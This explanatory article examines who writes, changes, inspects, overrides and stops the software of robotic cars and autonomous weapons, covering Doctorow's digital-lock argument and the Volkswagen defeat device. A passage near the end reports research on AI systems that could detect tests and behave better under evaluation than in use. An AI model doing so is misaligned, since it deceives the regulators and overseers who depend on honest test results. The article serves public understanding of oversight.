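# Who controls the software of robotic cars and military robots, and whose interests it serves

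## Robotic cars, military robots and the decisions their software makes

A robotic car is a car whose software does all the driving for at least part of a journey. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. People decide much of what these machines will do long before they act, through program code, training data, settings and contracts. Those people are seldom the ones who ride in the car, stand in its path or live near the target, so there is disagreement about who should control the software and whose interests it should serve.

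By 2015, writers on robotic cars had borrowed the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which the driver of a runaway trolley must choose which people to hit. They asked whether engineers should program a car to kill its occupant when the alternative is to kill other people. In December 2015, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow objected in *The problem with self-driving cars* that this skips the bigger question of how a manufacturer would stop owners from reprogramming a car designed to sacrifice them. He doubted that digital locks, which are meant to keep owners from reading or altering a device's software, could prevent this. An army that buys software from a private company is in a position like the car owner's, because the supplier may control the digital locks.

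### Which machines count

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard, sets out the six levels engineers use to grade driving software. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives and watches the road throughout. The software gives warnings or brief emergency help at Level 0, handles either steering or speed at Level 1, and both at Level 2. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system needs no such person but works only within a limited service area, while a Level 5 system would work on all roads in all conditions. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety agency, describes the bottom three levels as "you drive, you monitor" and the top two as "system drives, you ride". A robotic car, then, is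 a car with a feature of Level 3 or above switched on.

The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. It also describes the role the designers gave the human, whatever the human actually does. For SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a developer who states a feature's level, and the places and conditions it suits, makes a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

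Few private buyers can rely on such a promise yet. In July 2026, NHTSA was still telling American consumers that no self-driving vehicle was on sale and that every car on sale needed the driver's full attention. Companies such as Waymo do sell driverless rides, as Jalopnik's *Explaining The 6 Levels Of Automated Driving* notes. The typical occupant of an American robotic car is therefore a passenger in a company's vehicle, and Doctorow's owner, who might want to rewrite the program, is still mostly hypothetical.

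There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. States that met in Geneva in November 2026 gave their experts two more years to work on possible rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The American definition, from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), matches the one given above. Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Like the SAE scale, this definition classifies machines by what their designers leave to a human and hardly considers technical sophistication, so an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence.

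People often describe weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The first two correspond to what Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, called management by consent and management by exemption in a talk recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018).

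These phrases do not match the official categories exactly. The US directive counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous and calls it "operator-supervised". US policy did not require a human in the loop or even contain the phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the directive's 2023 text. The current directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics would prefer a requirement for meaningful human control, which roughly means enough human involvement that the machine's conduct follows human reasons and can be traced to a person.

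A remotely flown drone has no crew aboard, but its pilot or a commander can still make every decision about whom to attack, as Anews explains in its account of the Geneva talks. Such a drone can need more human labour than a crewed weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a typical drone strike in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who makes the decision. If the enemy jams the radio link, most of these drones drift off or fall. "Military robot" is a wider term than "autonomous weapon". In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney counted the remotely operated Predator as a robot to the extent that it did some of its own navigating, but did not count a remote-controlled toy car.

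The weapons that are hard to classify fall between remotely flown drones and weapons that find and attack targets on their own. According to a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets, rank the selected ones, time its own shot and steer itself to impact, provided that an operator chose the individual target or a "specific target group". Under the Department of Defense's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an officer sends against a particular column of tanks at a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of that model in the valley.

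Small changes of wording would greatly change which systems the definition covers. A U.S. Senate bill uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the "or" means that the phrase covers a system that only identifies targets and leaves the choice to an officer. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones, because they think the lethal decision is moving there. Their proposal is timely because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

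### From sensor data to action

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. In a car, the thinking usually consists of perception, prediction and planning, followed by execution. Saying that the software "decides" is shorthand for saying that it calculates a result in this way.

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a delivery van stopped at the kerb, and a shape moves at the van's front edge. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable identity. In this example, which uses invented figures, the shape has an estimated 30 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and a 70 per cent chance of being loose cardboard. Prediction software then estimates how each object may move over the next few seconds. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that the shape, if it is a pedestrian, will step into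 the road, so the chance of a person in the car's lane is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent.

Planning software compares several paths the car could take, such as holding its speed, slowing, or moving out towards oncoming traffic. It scores them with a cost function, a formula that adds up the drawbacks of each path, and picks the path with the lowest total. Execution software converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The cycle repeats with fresh data many times a second.

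Several of these stages affect who is put in danger, though none of them has to contain an instruction about whom to endanger. If the developer set the perception stage to discard any pedestrian it rates below 50 per cent, the planner never receives the 12 per cent risk and the car passes the van at full speed. With the cut-off at 20 per cent, the car slows down, but it will also slow down for a good deal of real cardboard, which irritates its passenger and the drivers behind. An engineer may regard choosing the cut-off as a technical adjustment, but it also trades the passenger's time against the pedestrian's safety.

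An early mistake in the software's processing carries through to later steps. At the National Academy of Engineering forum, the philosopher Patrick Lin mentioned that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can lead a machine to classify it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. The planner and the brakes may then work perfectly but act on the wrong information.

A weapon can run through a similar sequence, and the functions in the Pentagon's glossary fit it fairly well. Acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets is perception; ranking the selected targets and timing the shot is planning; and guiding the weapon onto the target is execution. The important difference is that in a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target partway through. But that person may be choosing among candidates picked out by the software, and here too someone has already set the confidence level at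 which a shape on a screen counts as a candidate.

### Written rules and trained software

Engineers can build these stages in two quite different ways. One is to write explicit rules into the code, such as slowing the car when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below two seconds. An investigator who reads the code after a crash can find the two-second figure and ask who chose it.

The other way is to train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs an action. A training procedure compares that action with what a human driver did, or scores it in a simulator, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network drives adequately in scenes that were not in the recordings.

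Developers often train only one stage of the driving software, most obviously perception. In a system trained end to end, one network or a jointly trained chain of networks turns sensor data into a path for the car, and it may not produce a readable list of objects along the way. When such a car brakes beside a van, it isn't following a braking rule that an engineer wrote. The braking results from many numbers set during training, and no single number represents vans or pedestrians.

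People still shape the car's behaviour indirectly, by choosing whose driving goes into the recordings, which errors the training procedure penalises most, and what test results are good enough for release. If the recorded drivers habitually squeezed past cyclists, the car may learn to do the same even though nobody wanted it to. Correcting a trained network is also harder than editing a written rule, because the developer has to add examples, train the network again, and then retest behaviour that had seemed fine in case the retraining changed it. Developers can also use written rules to limit what a trained planner does, for example by setting a maximum speed.

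Lin reminded the forum that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and that law and ethics treat premeditated acts differently from others. The remark applies exactly to the two-second rule. It applies less well to the trained network, because nobody considered this van or this shape in advance. But the developer did consider the data and the test results before choosing to release the system, and so seems to have premeditated a policy but not the individual act.

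AI tools now write ordinary program code too, so even rules that people can read may have no human author. Under Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026, development teams remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, and a human must review and approve any such change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

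### The parties and what they want

Ten parties come up repeatedly in disputes over these machines. The table lists their typical interests, though a particular company or officer may care about more.

| Party | Role | What it typically wants from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes or trains the software | Performance that sells, freedom to update, protection of its code and its name |
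| Manufacturer | Builds the vehicle or weapon | Few recalls and lawsuits, no tampering |
| Owner | Holds title to the machine | Use, repair and alteration on their own terms |
| Operator | Puts the machine to use, as a robotaxi company or military unit does | Reliability, low cost, a way to step in |
| Passenger | Rides without driving | A safe, quick and comfortable trip |
| Bystander | Can suffer harm without owning, operating or riding | Not to bear the risk of someone else's journey |
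| Regulator | Sets and enforces safety rules | Evidence of safety, power to order changes |
| Commander | Orders or authorises an attack | Weapons that carry out the intention, fast enough to matter |
| State | Buys weapons, makes law, answers to other states | Military advantage, independence from suppliers, legality |
| Civilian | Lives where the weapon operates | Not to become a target or incidental damage |

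One organisation can hold several of these roles. A robotaxi company may develop the software, own the cars and operate them, so passengers and bystanders deal with a single company. In American military procurement, the roles are more often separate. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises a Pentagon memorandum of 30 September 2026 that calls for a new acquisition process to connect operators, developers and manufacturers. The regulator's position is weaker than its powers suggest, at least for American cars, because companies test their own vehicles and certify their compliance with federal standards themselves.

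One person can also want opposite things in different roles. Fortune (2015) described a study in which Jean-François Bonnefon put crash scenarios to several hundred online workers. Most agreed with programming cars to minimise deaths. They were keen for other people to use self-driving cars, but less keen to use them themselves. The participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the crashes were hypothetical, so their answers are weak evidence of what anyone would buy. They do suggest that what people want from the software will depend on whether they picture themselves as pedestrians or passengers.

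### Power, benefit and answerability

The trolley problem is about whose interests the machine favours, while Doctorow's question is about who can determine what it does. A third question is who answers for what it did, by explaining, paying or going to prison. People often treat these as one question, as if whoever controls a machine must also profit from it and take the blame.

In one of Lin's examples, different parties determine a car's route, benefit from it and answer for the harm it causes. Navigation software sends the car down a residential street because that way is faster, although the street has more junctions and children play beside it. Suppose the car then hits a child, who had no say in how the route was chosen. The developer determined the route by writing software that gives more weight to saving time than to the extra danger. The choice favoured the passenger, who would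 have arrived sooner. Lin suggested that the party who answers for the harm is arguably the manufacturer, which may have bought the navigation software from someone else.

People can also be held responsible for outcomes they have hardly any power over. Ito told the National Academy of Engineering forum that a driver who is supposed to be supervising an automated car will be held responsible for a crash, even on a road so dull that nobody could keep paying attention. In his military example, a drone's software classifies a gathering as terrorists, but the operator thinks it is a wedding. An override would let the operator stop the strike, but Ito warned that it is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong. An operator who expects to be blamed for a mistaken override, but not for a mistaken strike, has a reason not to override the software.

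## What it means to control a machine's software

Controlling a machine's software can mean having the power to write, change, inspect, override or stop it. Ito's drone operator, for example, could stop a strike on a wedding but could not rewrite the program that had classified the guests as terrorists, and might be unable to find out why it had done so.

Writing the software means deciding, before anyone uses it, what it will do. This includes choosing the training data and setting cut-offs, such as the one that determined whether the robotaxi slowed for the shape beside the van. Changing the software means altering the program afterwards. Inspecting it means finding out what it does, by reading the code or testing the machine closely enough. Overriding it means replacing its decision in one case while the machine keeps working, as a driver does by taking the wheel. Stopping the machine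 means shutting it down or keeping it out of a place.

The table gives the usual holders of each power, although contracts and national laws vary.

| Power | Private car with driving automation | Robotaxi | Weapon bought from a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Carmaker and its suppliers | Developer, which is often the operator too | Contractor, to the armed force's specification |
| Change | Carmaker, by remote update; the owner only by getting past digital locks | Developer | Contractor, unless the contract gives the armed force the code and the tools |
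| Inspect | Carmaker; regulators and outside researchers in part | Developer; regulators through tests and reports | Contractor; the armed force as far as its contract and its own trials allow |
| Override | Person in the driver's seat | Company staff; the passenger can at most ask the car to pull over | Operator or commander, if the design leaves them time and a working link |
| Stop | Driver; carmaker, for a feature; regulator, through a recall | Company; licensing agency; police in some places | Commander; contractor indirectly, by ending its support |

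A contractor may also keep some influence over what an armed force uses the software for, through contract terms or the way it trains the system.

Owning a machine guarantees none of these powers. In his 2012 talk *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, Doctorow described a robotic parking garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, that held 314 cars. When the garage's owners disputed a licensing bill in 2006, the software supplier locked down the software with the cars inside. The owners paid to have it unlocked, still maintaining that they owed nothing. The supplier had no claim on the cars, but its power to stop the garage let it force the owners to pay.

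### Doctorow's argument against locking cars

When Doctorow asked in 2015 how a manufacturer would keep owners from reprogramming their cars, he was asking about the power to change. He thought that manufacturers would fail and that the attempt would do harm. His argument has four steps:

1. A manufacturer that programs cars to sacrifice their occupants in some crashes must stop the occupants from reprogramming them.
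2. People break digital locks, usually without much trouble.
3. A lock has to hide files and running processes from the owner, so an intruder who takes it over can hide there too.
4. Locking a car therefore makes it less safe.

Doctorow's summary of his column, *If you think self-driving cars have a Trolley Problem* (2015), focuses on the need for a lock and how easy it is to break. He explained the danger of hidden programs more fully in the 2012 talk.

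He accepts that there is a strong case for a lock, since the software steers a fast, heavy object among pedestrians. Digitopoly's *Who should control your car's software* (2015), a reply to the column, gives the economic reason. An owner may gain from altering the car while other people bear the risk. Economists call this an externality, and governments often restrict people's choices because of it. Bonnefon's respondents might be tempted to alter their cars, since they wanted other people to use cars programmed to minimise deaths but were less keen to ride in one themselves. But crashes that force a choice between lives are rare, and most owners who tampered would probably do it for everyday reasons. Someone tired of braking for cardboard might raise the cut-off for pedestrians from 20 per cent to 50. Other people would then have reason to restrain the owner even if no car had ever been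 programmed to kill its occupant.

It is less clear that the restraint has to be a lock. Schneier (2015), in *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things*, agreed with Doctorow that we will want to prevent owners from making certain changes but that digital locks do not work, and concluded that "we have a problem". Some of his readers saw no problem, including one who compared the car to a hammer, which has nothing to stop its user from hitting someone, and wanted to hold a trial if altered software kills a person. The prospect of a trial may deter some owners, but the trial itself would happen only after someone had died. Another reader suggested building the safety limits into the hardware, as makers of medical equipment did after faulty software gave patients lethal doses of radiation. A hardware limiter could cap a car's speed, but it could not recognize a pedestrian.

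### Do broken locks make locking pointless?

Doctorow cites mobile phones as evidence that people break digital locks. Before the British telecoms regulator clarified in 2002 that unlocking a phone was legal, people could use software from the internet or pay an illicit business to do it. Afterwards, they could have it done at the newsagent's or the dry-cleaner's. He concludes that rules protecting digital locks mainly ensure that people reconfigure their devices without the help of a business.

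That effect could matter a great deal for road safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are a million robotic cars. One owner in ten would alter the software if any garage could legally do it, but only one in a thousand would if they had to find an illicit program. The lock then cuts the number of altered cars from 100,000 to 1,000, and the danger to bystanders falls roughly in proportion. A lock can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, although Doctorow wrote that if cars are safe only when nobody can reconfigure them, "they will never be safe". In his 2012 talk, he said that self-driving cars must be conservative in their own conduct and liberal in what they expect of others, because a system that relies on every other vehicle behaving well will fail. Cars designed this way could cope with a few altered ones.

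This reply holds only if locks stay difficult to break, but Doctorow observed that once a skilled attacker extracts the secret behind a lock, everyone else can use it. Engine tuning has become somewhat easier in this way. *Cyber-Security Internals of a Skoda Octavia vRS* (2019) describes how tuners used to remove a car's engine computer and open it up to rewrite its settings. Now they can often do this through the diagnostic socket, although the Skoda's communication protocol makes it harder than on other cars, and shops sell plug-in devices advertised as improving performance. Carmakers cannot simply leave out this access, because the law requires an interface to the car's internal network, as the computing magazine *;login:* (2015) points out. A lock on driving software would probably stop most owners at first, but fewer as the tools for breaking it spread.

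Governments also limit modification without using digital locks. The US Clean Air Act prohibits the sale of parts that bypass or disable a car's emission controls. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, lists cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought in 2013 against two parts manufacturers, Casper's Electronics and Edge Products. Such a ban affects businesses, as Doctorow thought the rules on digital locks mainly did, but it hides nothing from the car's owner.

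Enforcing a ban against individual owners is harder. A reader of Schneier's site, "cf", described the Volkswagen he built from a wreck when he was young. A wheel came off, the brake pedal fell apart as he drove, and he worked the turn signals by hand with a toggle switch, but only when a police car was behind him. Nobody caught him. He argued that no agency could inspect every car, and that other drivers would have to live with altered robotic cars as they had always lived with cars like his. Altered software would be even harder to spot from the roadside. Digitopoly adds that robotic cars may need to work together, and so may need to identify altered cars nearby, much as a driver would want to know which other drivers were drunk.

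### Does a lock have to hide anything?

In the 2012 talk, Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the one a regulator wants to ban. The nearest thing is an ordinary computer with an extra program that finds and blocks the forbidden act. The owner would delete that program if they could find it, so the manufacturer has to hide it and make it impossible to shut down. An intruder who gains control of the hiding place can then do things to the computer that its owner cannot detect.

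Copy protection depends on hiding a key from the machine's owner. A film player has to contain the key that unscrambles the film, so the manufacturer must keep the owner from finding it. A car can refuse altered software without containing a secret key, by checking signatures. The developer runs the program through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The car holds the matching public key. Before the car installs or starts a program, a chip recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered even one line of the program.

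Doctorow favoured chips of this kind, provided that the owner decides whose signatures to trust. Under this arrangement, which he called "certainty", the chip reports who signed the software and the owner chooses whether to run it. Under what he called "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted signers and refuses everything else. Even lockdown does not require a hidden program inside the car. Because the secret key stays with the developer, the developer could publish all the code and let the owner see every running process, and the car would still reject altered versions. A reader of the Linux news site LWN proposed much the same in a 2015 comment on the site's *The Internet of criminal things* (2015), suggesting that anyone should be able to check the code but that people should be able to install only certified changes.

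In the summer of 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could remotely take over important functions of a car. Their attack did not exploit a digital lock, although it is sometimes taken to support Doctorow. One of the chips they reprogrammed accepted new firmware without checking for a signature, so a lock that required one would have hindered them.

Signature checks create another danger, because every car of a model accepts software signed with the same key. An owner who tampers with the software endangers the people around one car, but a thief who steals the signing key, or an official who demands its use, could alter the whole fleet. Doctorow also warned that if the state certifies the software in cars, it will be tempted to do the same for phones and computers. Publishing the code would not answer these objections, which are about concentrated power.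 Doctorow's claim that locks make cars less safe holds for locks that depend on secrecy inside the car, but he did not show that it holds for signature checks.

According to the hosts' summary of *The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer* (Doctorow, 2012), Doctorow thought that neither users nor outside attackers should be able to violate the firmware of aircraft, reactors and probably self-driving cars. That seems to prevent even owners from changing the firmware, unless "users" meant only people who do not own the machine. He spent much of the talk on the distinction between owners and users.

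### Passengers in somebody else's car

The argument so far concerns owners, but the typical passenger in an American robotic car does not own it. Techdirt's *If We're Not Careful, Self-Driving Cars Will Be The Cornerstone* quotes Doctorow anticipating a future in which driverless fleets replace private cars. In that future, passengers will have no right to change or even monitor the software, and the fleet's owner will be able to override it. There may be an emergency brake, as on the London Underground, though Doctorow could as easily imagine an insurer forbidding one as requiring it.

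Fleet ownership removes most of the problem Doctorow began with, because the occupant can't reprogram the car and the company that could is usually the one that wrote the software. Bystanders gain some protection from selfish passengers, but both groups now depend on the company's priorities. In the 2012 talk, Doctorow imagined a car-rental firm adjusting the navigation so that its customers always drove past certain billboards. A robotaxi company could do the same, and passengers would have trouble telling whether it had chosen their route for speed or for an advertiser.

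Doctorow looked for a way to give users some power over machines they do not own. He suggested that a customer in an internet café could suspend the café's operating system, start their own from a memory stick, and hand the computer back unaltered. This would protect the customer and the café from each other. He admitted that the idea makes little sense for lifts, turnstiles and buses, which people share and use briefly. It makes little sense for a robotaxi either, because no responsible regulator would let a passenger load their own driving program for a ten-minute trip. A passenger can reasonably expect a way to stop the car and get out.

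### Updates over the air

A developer can change a car's software long after the sale. The developer corrects or retrains the software, signs the new version and sends it to the cars over the mobile network. Each car checks the signature, installs the update while parked and restarts, so an owner may find that the car drives differently the next morning.

As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tesla temporarily increased the range of some customers' cars to help them escape. According to DSHR's Blog (2017), Tesla sold 60 and 75 kilowatt-hour versions with identical batteries, and software in the cheaper car misreported its capacity to the charger and the owner. Tesla therefore decided when owners could use the extra capacity already in their cars. The same remote connection delivers safety fixes. Physics World's *How to hack a self-driving car* lists downloading them among the reasons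 a self-driving car must be able to go online, which also gives attackers more ways in. In January 2026, the security writer Cluley reported on a hacking attack that had locked Russian owners out of their cars.

American copyright law affects whether owners may change a machine's software themselves. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which include a car's software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. General Motors tried to prevent an exemption for vehicle software, according to The Illusion of More's *Right to Jailbreak Auto Software May be a Moot Point*, but the Librarian granted one in 2015. The current exemption runs until October 2027 and covers diagnosis, repair and lawful modification.

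The exemption is no defence for breaking safety or emissions rules. It also leaves in place the ban on selling tools for breaking software locks, so an owner who may legally break a lock still has to find the means to do it. The exemption does not require the carmaker to hand over code or keys. It is uncertain whether unlocking the spare capacity in a Tesla battery would count as lawful modification, although DSHR's Blog calls it a crime.

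UN Regulation 156 covers software changes made by the manufacturer. It applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing updates that records the software version in each car, protects updates against tampering and makes sure that a failed installation leaves the car safe. If an update affects anything the authorities approved when they allowed the model on sale, the manufacturer has to go back to them first. The manufacturer must also tell the user what an update is for, but the regulation gives owners little power to refuse it.

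Since 2021, manufacturers in China have needed government approval before they add or update an automated-driving function remotely. The authorities tightened their supervision of updates in a joint notice of February 2025, and a compulsory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect for new models in January 2026. American regulators mostly act after release. A company can send out new driving software without asking NHTSA, which can then press for a recall if the software proves dangerous. The recall may be a remote update too, as in December 2023, when Tesla revised its driver-assistance software in about two million cars. Prior approval gives the public a say before release, but it also delays the repair of known faults.

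### Who can stop a robotic car

Techdirt asked whether police would get access to a car's code to pull it over. California instead goes through the company, so the officer at the roadside doesn't touch the software. Since July 2026, emergency officials there have been able to send a robotaxi company a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can issue a notice to the company.

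This arrangement avoids one of Doctorow's worries. In the 2012 talk, he imagined a car that drives itself to the repossession yard, and warned that criminals or secret police will eventually hijack any means of taking over someone's machine remotely. If every patrol car could halt any robotaxi, a thief could do the same with one stolen police device. In California, the thief would have to deceive or break into the company. But if the company's own link to its cars fails, the police can't move them either.

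Licensing gives officials a slower and more complete form of control. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her. The department also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation the company disputed. Cities often have less power than the agencies above them. San Francisco officials had objected two months earlier to a large expansion of robotaxi services, but the state controlled the permits, and a state commission approved the expansion.

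### Volkswagen and the power to inspect

Officials who can ban a car still need a way to find out when its software justifies a ban. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-documented test of whether they can, although that software controlled diesel engines, not driving.

Under American law, a defeat device is a component that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the official test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had defeat devices. They met the emission limits in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Worldwide, Volkswagen reportedly installed the defeat-device software in 11 million vehicles.

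The device worked because regulators tested cars in a predictable way. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The standard American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets a manufacturer program the car to recognise the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the mechanism from the engine computer's code. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set limits, as they usually were in ordinary driving too, it treated the drive as a possible test. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, using up to seven pairs of curves, most of which matched known emissions tests. Once the drive had gone outside every pair, the software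 switched to its road settings. It kept emissions low until it could rule out a test because treating an ordinary drive as a test did the manufacturer little harm, whereas treating a test as an ordinary drive could have exposed the manufacturer.

With its road settings, the engine could recirculate less of its exhaust gas. Recirculation cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to make it last 120,000. Cheating spared the manufacturer an expensive problem and may have given owners better performance or fuel economy, but it exposed everyone who breathed the exhaust to more nitrogen oxides. Nobody had asked the owners whether they wanted this trade-off.

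Official inspection missed all this for years. Yacobucci reports that manufacturers tested their own cars after production and EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its laboratory, but neither programme found a problem. It was discovered after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* recounts. The engineers measured emissions on real roads, where some of the cars far exceeded the American limits. A BMW diesel met its targets, which suggests that compliance was technically possible.

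Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements.

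Road tests had shown that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, and researchers learned how by reading the code. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the telltale comparison of curves, ran it on 926 versions of the engine software, and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. They were only potential because a device can be present but inactive. In 268 of those versions, the test detection could affect exhaust recirculation, and the researchers confirmed that it did in 247. They also found that some software released in December 2014, when California was already investigating, had begun to check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers.

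The code also showed that several companies can share the power to write a machine's software. Bosch built the engine computer and wrote its software, and carmakers adjusted it for each model by setting numerical values. In its documents, Bosch called the detection routine a "customer-specific acoustic condition", and the customer was Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers had written any of the code, and concluded that Bosch had created the defeat device and Volkswagen had enabled it.

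Contag and colleagues got much of their material from car-tuning enthusiasts, who had been trading Bosch's confidential documents and copies of the software online. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked the important parts against the code. Digital locks are meant to keep such enthusiasts out, and if the locks on these cars had worked perfectly, the public might know far less about what Volkswagen did.

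Investigators can also catch some cheating without reading any code, by changing the test slightly. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) starts from the rule that if the speeds in a drive stay within a set margin of the official test, the emissions should stay within a set margin too. The researchers drove a diesel car through the European test, then through a version with a wave added to the speeds that changed them by less than 14 km/h. Emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to 3.24 times the original figure, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. Another variation changed them by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. A result like the first shows that something is wrong, but not whether anyone intended it. The method also needs a real car, because the public has no access to suitable emissions models and, as *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) warns, nobody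 can simply trust a model supplied by the manufacturer.

Robotic cars and weapons also face tests that their developers can study in advance. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems can have the same structure, in which something detects the test and something switches the behaviour, so that the results are better in the test than in use. This could be much harder to find in a trained driving network. The search program that Contag and colleagues used looked for an explicit comparison with test curves. It was not designed to catch even the simpler device that they found by hand in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its exhaust filter for nitrogen oxides less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. A network might respond to the look of a test track without any line of code that mentions one. An inspector would have to vary the weather, the road and the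 behaviour of the pedestrians. An army that tries out a weapon only on the contractor's own range has much the same problem as EPA has when it tests cars on rollers.

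## How a driving program weighs one person's interests against another's

A person's interests are what is good for them, and their values are what they think ought to count. A passenger who is late for work has an interest in overtaking the cyclist ahead, but may still believe that the cyclist's safety matters more. The online workers in Bonnefon's study had a similar conflict between their interests and their values over cars that minimise deaths. A driving program contains estimates of how each manoeuvre would affect people, and it may also contain numbers that set how much each effect counts. The program has no interests or values of its own. Those numbers reflect the values of whoever set them, or sometimes just that nobody thought about the matter.

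Even ordinary driving divides risk among people. A car that keeps towards the centre line gives cyclists at the kerb more room and oncoming drivers less. Following the car in front closely saves the passenger a little time but puts the people ahead at more risk. Hardly anyone notices these choices because nearly all of them end without a collision, but a fleet repeats them millions of times. The dilemma in which a car must hit somebody is a rare, extreme case of the same problem.

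### Expected harm and the price of a second

Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. If severity is scored from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst injury, a one-in-1,000 chance of an injury scored 0.1 has the same expected harm as a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst injury. Somebody has to choose those scores before the program can compare expected harms.

Now suppose that a robotic car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Its planner scores each option with this cost function:

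J = w_o·R_o + w_c·R_c + w_t·delay

R_o is the expected harm to the car's occupant, R_c is the expected harm to the cyclist, and the delay is in seconds. The weights w_o, w_c and w_t set how much each counts. The table uses invented figures and lists the weights in that order. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Option | R_o | R_c | Delay | J with weights (1, 1, 0.1) | J with weights (1, 1, 0.3) | J with weights (3, 1, 0.3) |
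|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **9** |
| B: pass wide, towards oncoming traffic | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | **6** | 14 |
| C: wait behind | 1 | 1 | 20 | **4** | 8 | 10 |

In the second weighting, the developer raises the weight on each second of delay from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves the weights on both people's safety unchanged. The car now swings out instead of waiting, which doubles the cyclist's risk and quadruples the occupant's.

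The third weighting counts the occupant's safety triple, but that alone does not explain why the car squeezes past the cyclist. If the occupant's weight stays at 3 and the weight on time returns to 0.1 per second, waiting scores 6 and passing close scores 9, so the car takes the lower score and waits. The two options are equally safe for the occupant, so the choice between them depends only on whether saving 20 seconds outweighs five extra units of risk to the cyclist. The formula favours passing close once the weight on time exceeds 0.25 per second.

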